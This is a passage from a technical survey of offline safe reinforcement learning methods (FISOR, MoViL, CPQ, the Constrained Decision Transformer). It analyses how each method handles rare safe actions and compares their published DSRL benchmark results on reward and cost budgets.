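- If V_h(s) ≤ 0, the weight is exp(A_r/α₁) for actions with Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and zero for all others.
- If V_h(s) > 0, the weight is exp(−A_h/α₂), which favours lower hazard.

Here A_r and A_h are the advantages for reward and hazard, and α₁ and α₂ control how closely the policy follows the data.

In a feasible state, FISOR gives dangerous actions zero weight, however often they appear in the data. A safe action with a 2% share therefore rises to 100% if all the others are dangerous. This works only if FISOR classifies the state as feasible. Suppose the safe action has a hazard of −1 and the others +1. With τ = 0.9, the reversed expectile V_h is 0.69, so FISOR treats the state as infeasible and uses the soft weight. With α₂ = 1, the policy then takes the safe action only 13% of the time. V_h becomes negative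 only when τ exceeds 0.98. If the safe action is missing from the data, no value of τ helps.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, checked FISOR's feasible region against the known answer in a simulated car problem. FISOR never classified an unsafe state as safe, but it classified 5.5% of the safe states as unsafe. They attribute these errors to discounting in the hazard critic, which moves the boundary away from zero.

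MoViL learns a sequence of yes-or-no classifiers for staying safe over one step, two steps and so on. It normally keeps a state only if the logged actions lead to safety with an estimated probability of at least 0.1. A state whose only safe action makes up 2% of the logged actions there would be dropped unless its own recorded trajectory stayed safe for long enough. MoViL's guarantee assumes deterministic outcomes and covers only regions where the behaviour policy was likely enough to act safely.

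### CPQ: a higher predicted cost for unseen actions

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) allows the policy to propose unseen actions but makes them look expensive. Xu and colleagues designed it because simple combinations of safe and offline methods performed poorly. CPQ trains its cost critic to minimise

error on the records − ω × average Q_c over actions flagged as unseen,

where the weight ω controls how far predicted costs rise. The reward critic then counts future reward only from next actions whose predicted cost is within the limit. In the one-step example from the section on what the reference policy does, CPQ would raise the predicted cost of the unseen action C from 0.05 to above the budget of 0.1 and so exclude it.

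CPQ needs a model of the logged actions to flag unseen ones. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the records and flags an action if its latent code lies too far from the usual distribution. CPQ therefore has the same weaknesses as methods that use a clone. If the autoencoder accepts C, the predicted cost stays at 0.05. If it rejects a rare emergency manoeuvre, CPQ makes the safest action look dangerous. Higher predicted costs can also spread to nearby logged actions, because one network estimates the cost of every action.

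Chemingui and colleagues report results that fit both kinds of failure, although the results do not show the cause. CPQ's average cost in Safety Gymnasium was 2.88 times the budget. In MetaDrive, its cost was only 0.07 times the budget, but its average reward was −0.06, below the lowest return in the data.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) of Liu and colleagues has no critics. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, takes as input the recent states and actions, the reward still to come, and the cost still to come. During training, the reward and cost still to come are computed from the rest of the recorded trajectory, and the network learns to predict the logged action. At run time, the user supplies a desired reward R and cost C, and after each step the agent subtracts the reward and cost it has just received from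 these targets. Liu and colleagues chose this design so that a user can change the cost budget without retraining. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pursue the same goal.

Bayes' rule shows what the network learns. Leaving out the earlier history,

π(a | s, R, C) = β(a | s) × Pr(R, C | s, a) / Pr(R, C | s),

where the probabilities describe what followed in the data. The result is again the behaviour policy times a weight. This weight is the chance that the original policies would have achieved the requested pair after action a, so it also rewards luck, like the trajectory filters in the section on unsafe data.

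If no trajectory has the requested pair of reward and cost, both probabilities in the fraction are zero and the formula is undefined. Suppose cautious drivers earned a reward of 50 at a cost of 5, and hasty drivers earned 90 at a cost of 40. A user who requests a reward of 90 and a cost of 10 wants a result that neither group achieved. The network may copy the hasty drivers to match the reward, and so incur four times the requested cost. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by adding training examples that label a good safe trajectory with an unattainable reward. In this example, the cautious drive would also appear with the label (90, 10), which trains the network to prioritise cost over reward. The relabelling works only if the data contain a suitable safe trajectory.

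The problem can also arise during a run. An unlucky collision may reduce the remaining cost target to zero in a state from which every recorded driver went on to incur further cost.

### Recent results on DSRL

Chemingui et al. and Brahmanage and Kumar both used the benchmark's usual budgets, training runs and test episodes. The table gives their averages as normalised reward / normalised cost. LSPC is the latent-safety method from the section on unsafe data.

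| Method | Results from | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | Chemingui and colleagues | 0.28 / 2.88 | 0.34 / 0.89 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| CDT | Chemingui and colleagues | 0.54 / 1.66 | 0.67 / 1.09 | 0.35 / 0.69 |
| CDT | Brahmanage and Kumar | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS (IQL) | Chemingui and colleagues | 0.36 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.36 / 0.51 |
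| CAPS | Brahmanage and Kumar | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| LSPC | Brahmanage and Kumar | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | Brahmanage and Kumar | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

BCRL met the average budget on all 38 tasks. In their own tests, Chemingui and colleagues found that CAPS with IQL met it on 34 tasks and CDT on 19. BCRL earned nearly twice as much reward as CAPS in MetaDrive, but its lead in the other two simulators is small.

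The scores aren't fully comparable, even with matching budgets and numbers of runs. The two papers report CDT costs in Safety Gymnasium that differ by 0.60, three times the gap between BCRL and CAPS there. Brahmanage and Kumar's CDT scores equal the 2023 benchmark results on BallCircle, CarCircle and PointButton2, so they were probably taken from there, while Chemingui and colleagues ran CDT themselves. On PointButton2, CDT's cost is 1.57 in one table and 2.85 in the other.

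FISOR appears in neither comparison. Wang and Zhang tested it on 17 tasks with a single budget of 10, three training runs and 20 episodes per run.

| Method | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 0.33 / 3.10 | −0.06 / 0.12 | 13 of 17 |
| CDT | 0.73 / 1.41 | 0.44 / 1.18 | 6 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.50 / 0.88 | 0.71 / 1.09 | 9 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.43 / 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 16 of 17 |
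| MoViL | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.03 | 17 of 17 |

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported that FISOR was safe on every task they tested. In this newer test, it exceeded the budget on one task, the easy MetaDrive road with dense traffic, where its cost was 1.26. FISOR and MoViL are both designed for zero violations and cannot deliberately use the cost that a budget allows, so comparing rewards at a budget of 10 favours methods that can.

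MoViL, the safest method in this table, acts through an explicit clone of the best 20% of the low-cost trajectories, ranked by reward. It checks each action with a safety classifier. If an action fails, MoViL uses a cost critic to choose the action with the lowest estimated cost from ten candidates near the clone's action. On the Bullet tasks, always making this substitution gave a higher cost than making it only after a failed check. This fits the earlier point that minimising over noisy cost estimates favours actions whose costs are underestimated.

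Chemingui and colleagues came closest to testing logged-action critics when they built CAPS on SAC+BC as well as IQL. SAC+BC evaluates the policy's own actions and adds a cloning penalty. The IQL version met the budget on 34 of the 38 tasks and the SAC+BC version on 30. IQL had the lower average cost in Safety Gymnasium (0.72 against 1.02), but a much higher one in Bullet Safety Gym (0.79 against 0.29). With the tightest limits tested, 10 in Safety Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, the IQL version was safe on 18 tasks and the SAC+BC version on 15. With limits of 80 and 40, the IQL version was safe on 33 and the SAC+BC version on 35. Avoiding unseen actions in critic training therefore seems to help on some tasks, though the two versions also extract their policies differently.

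Individual runs can also differ widely from these averages. On PointButton1, BCRL's mean normalised cost is 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been far over budget. All these tests use the standard datasets, which contain many safe trajectories. None of the tests varies how often the safe action appears, so they do not show which method would recover a safe action that appears 2% of the time.
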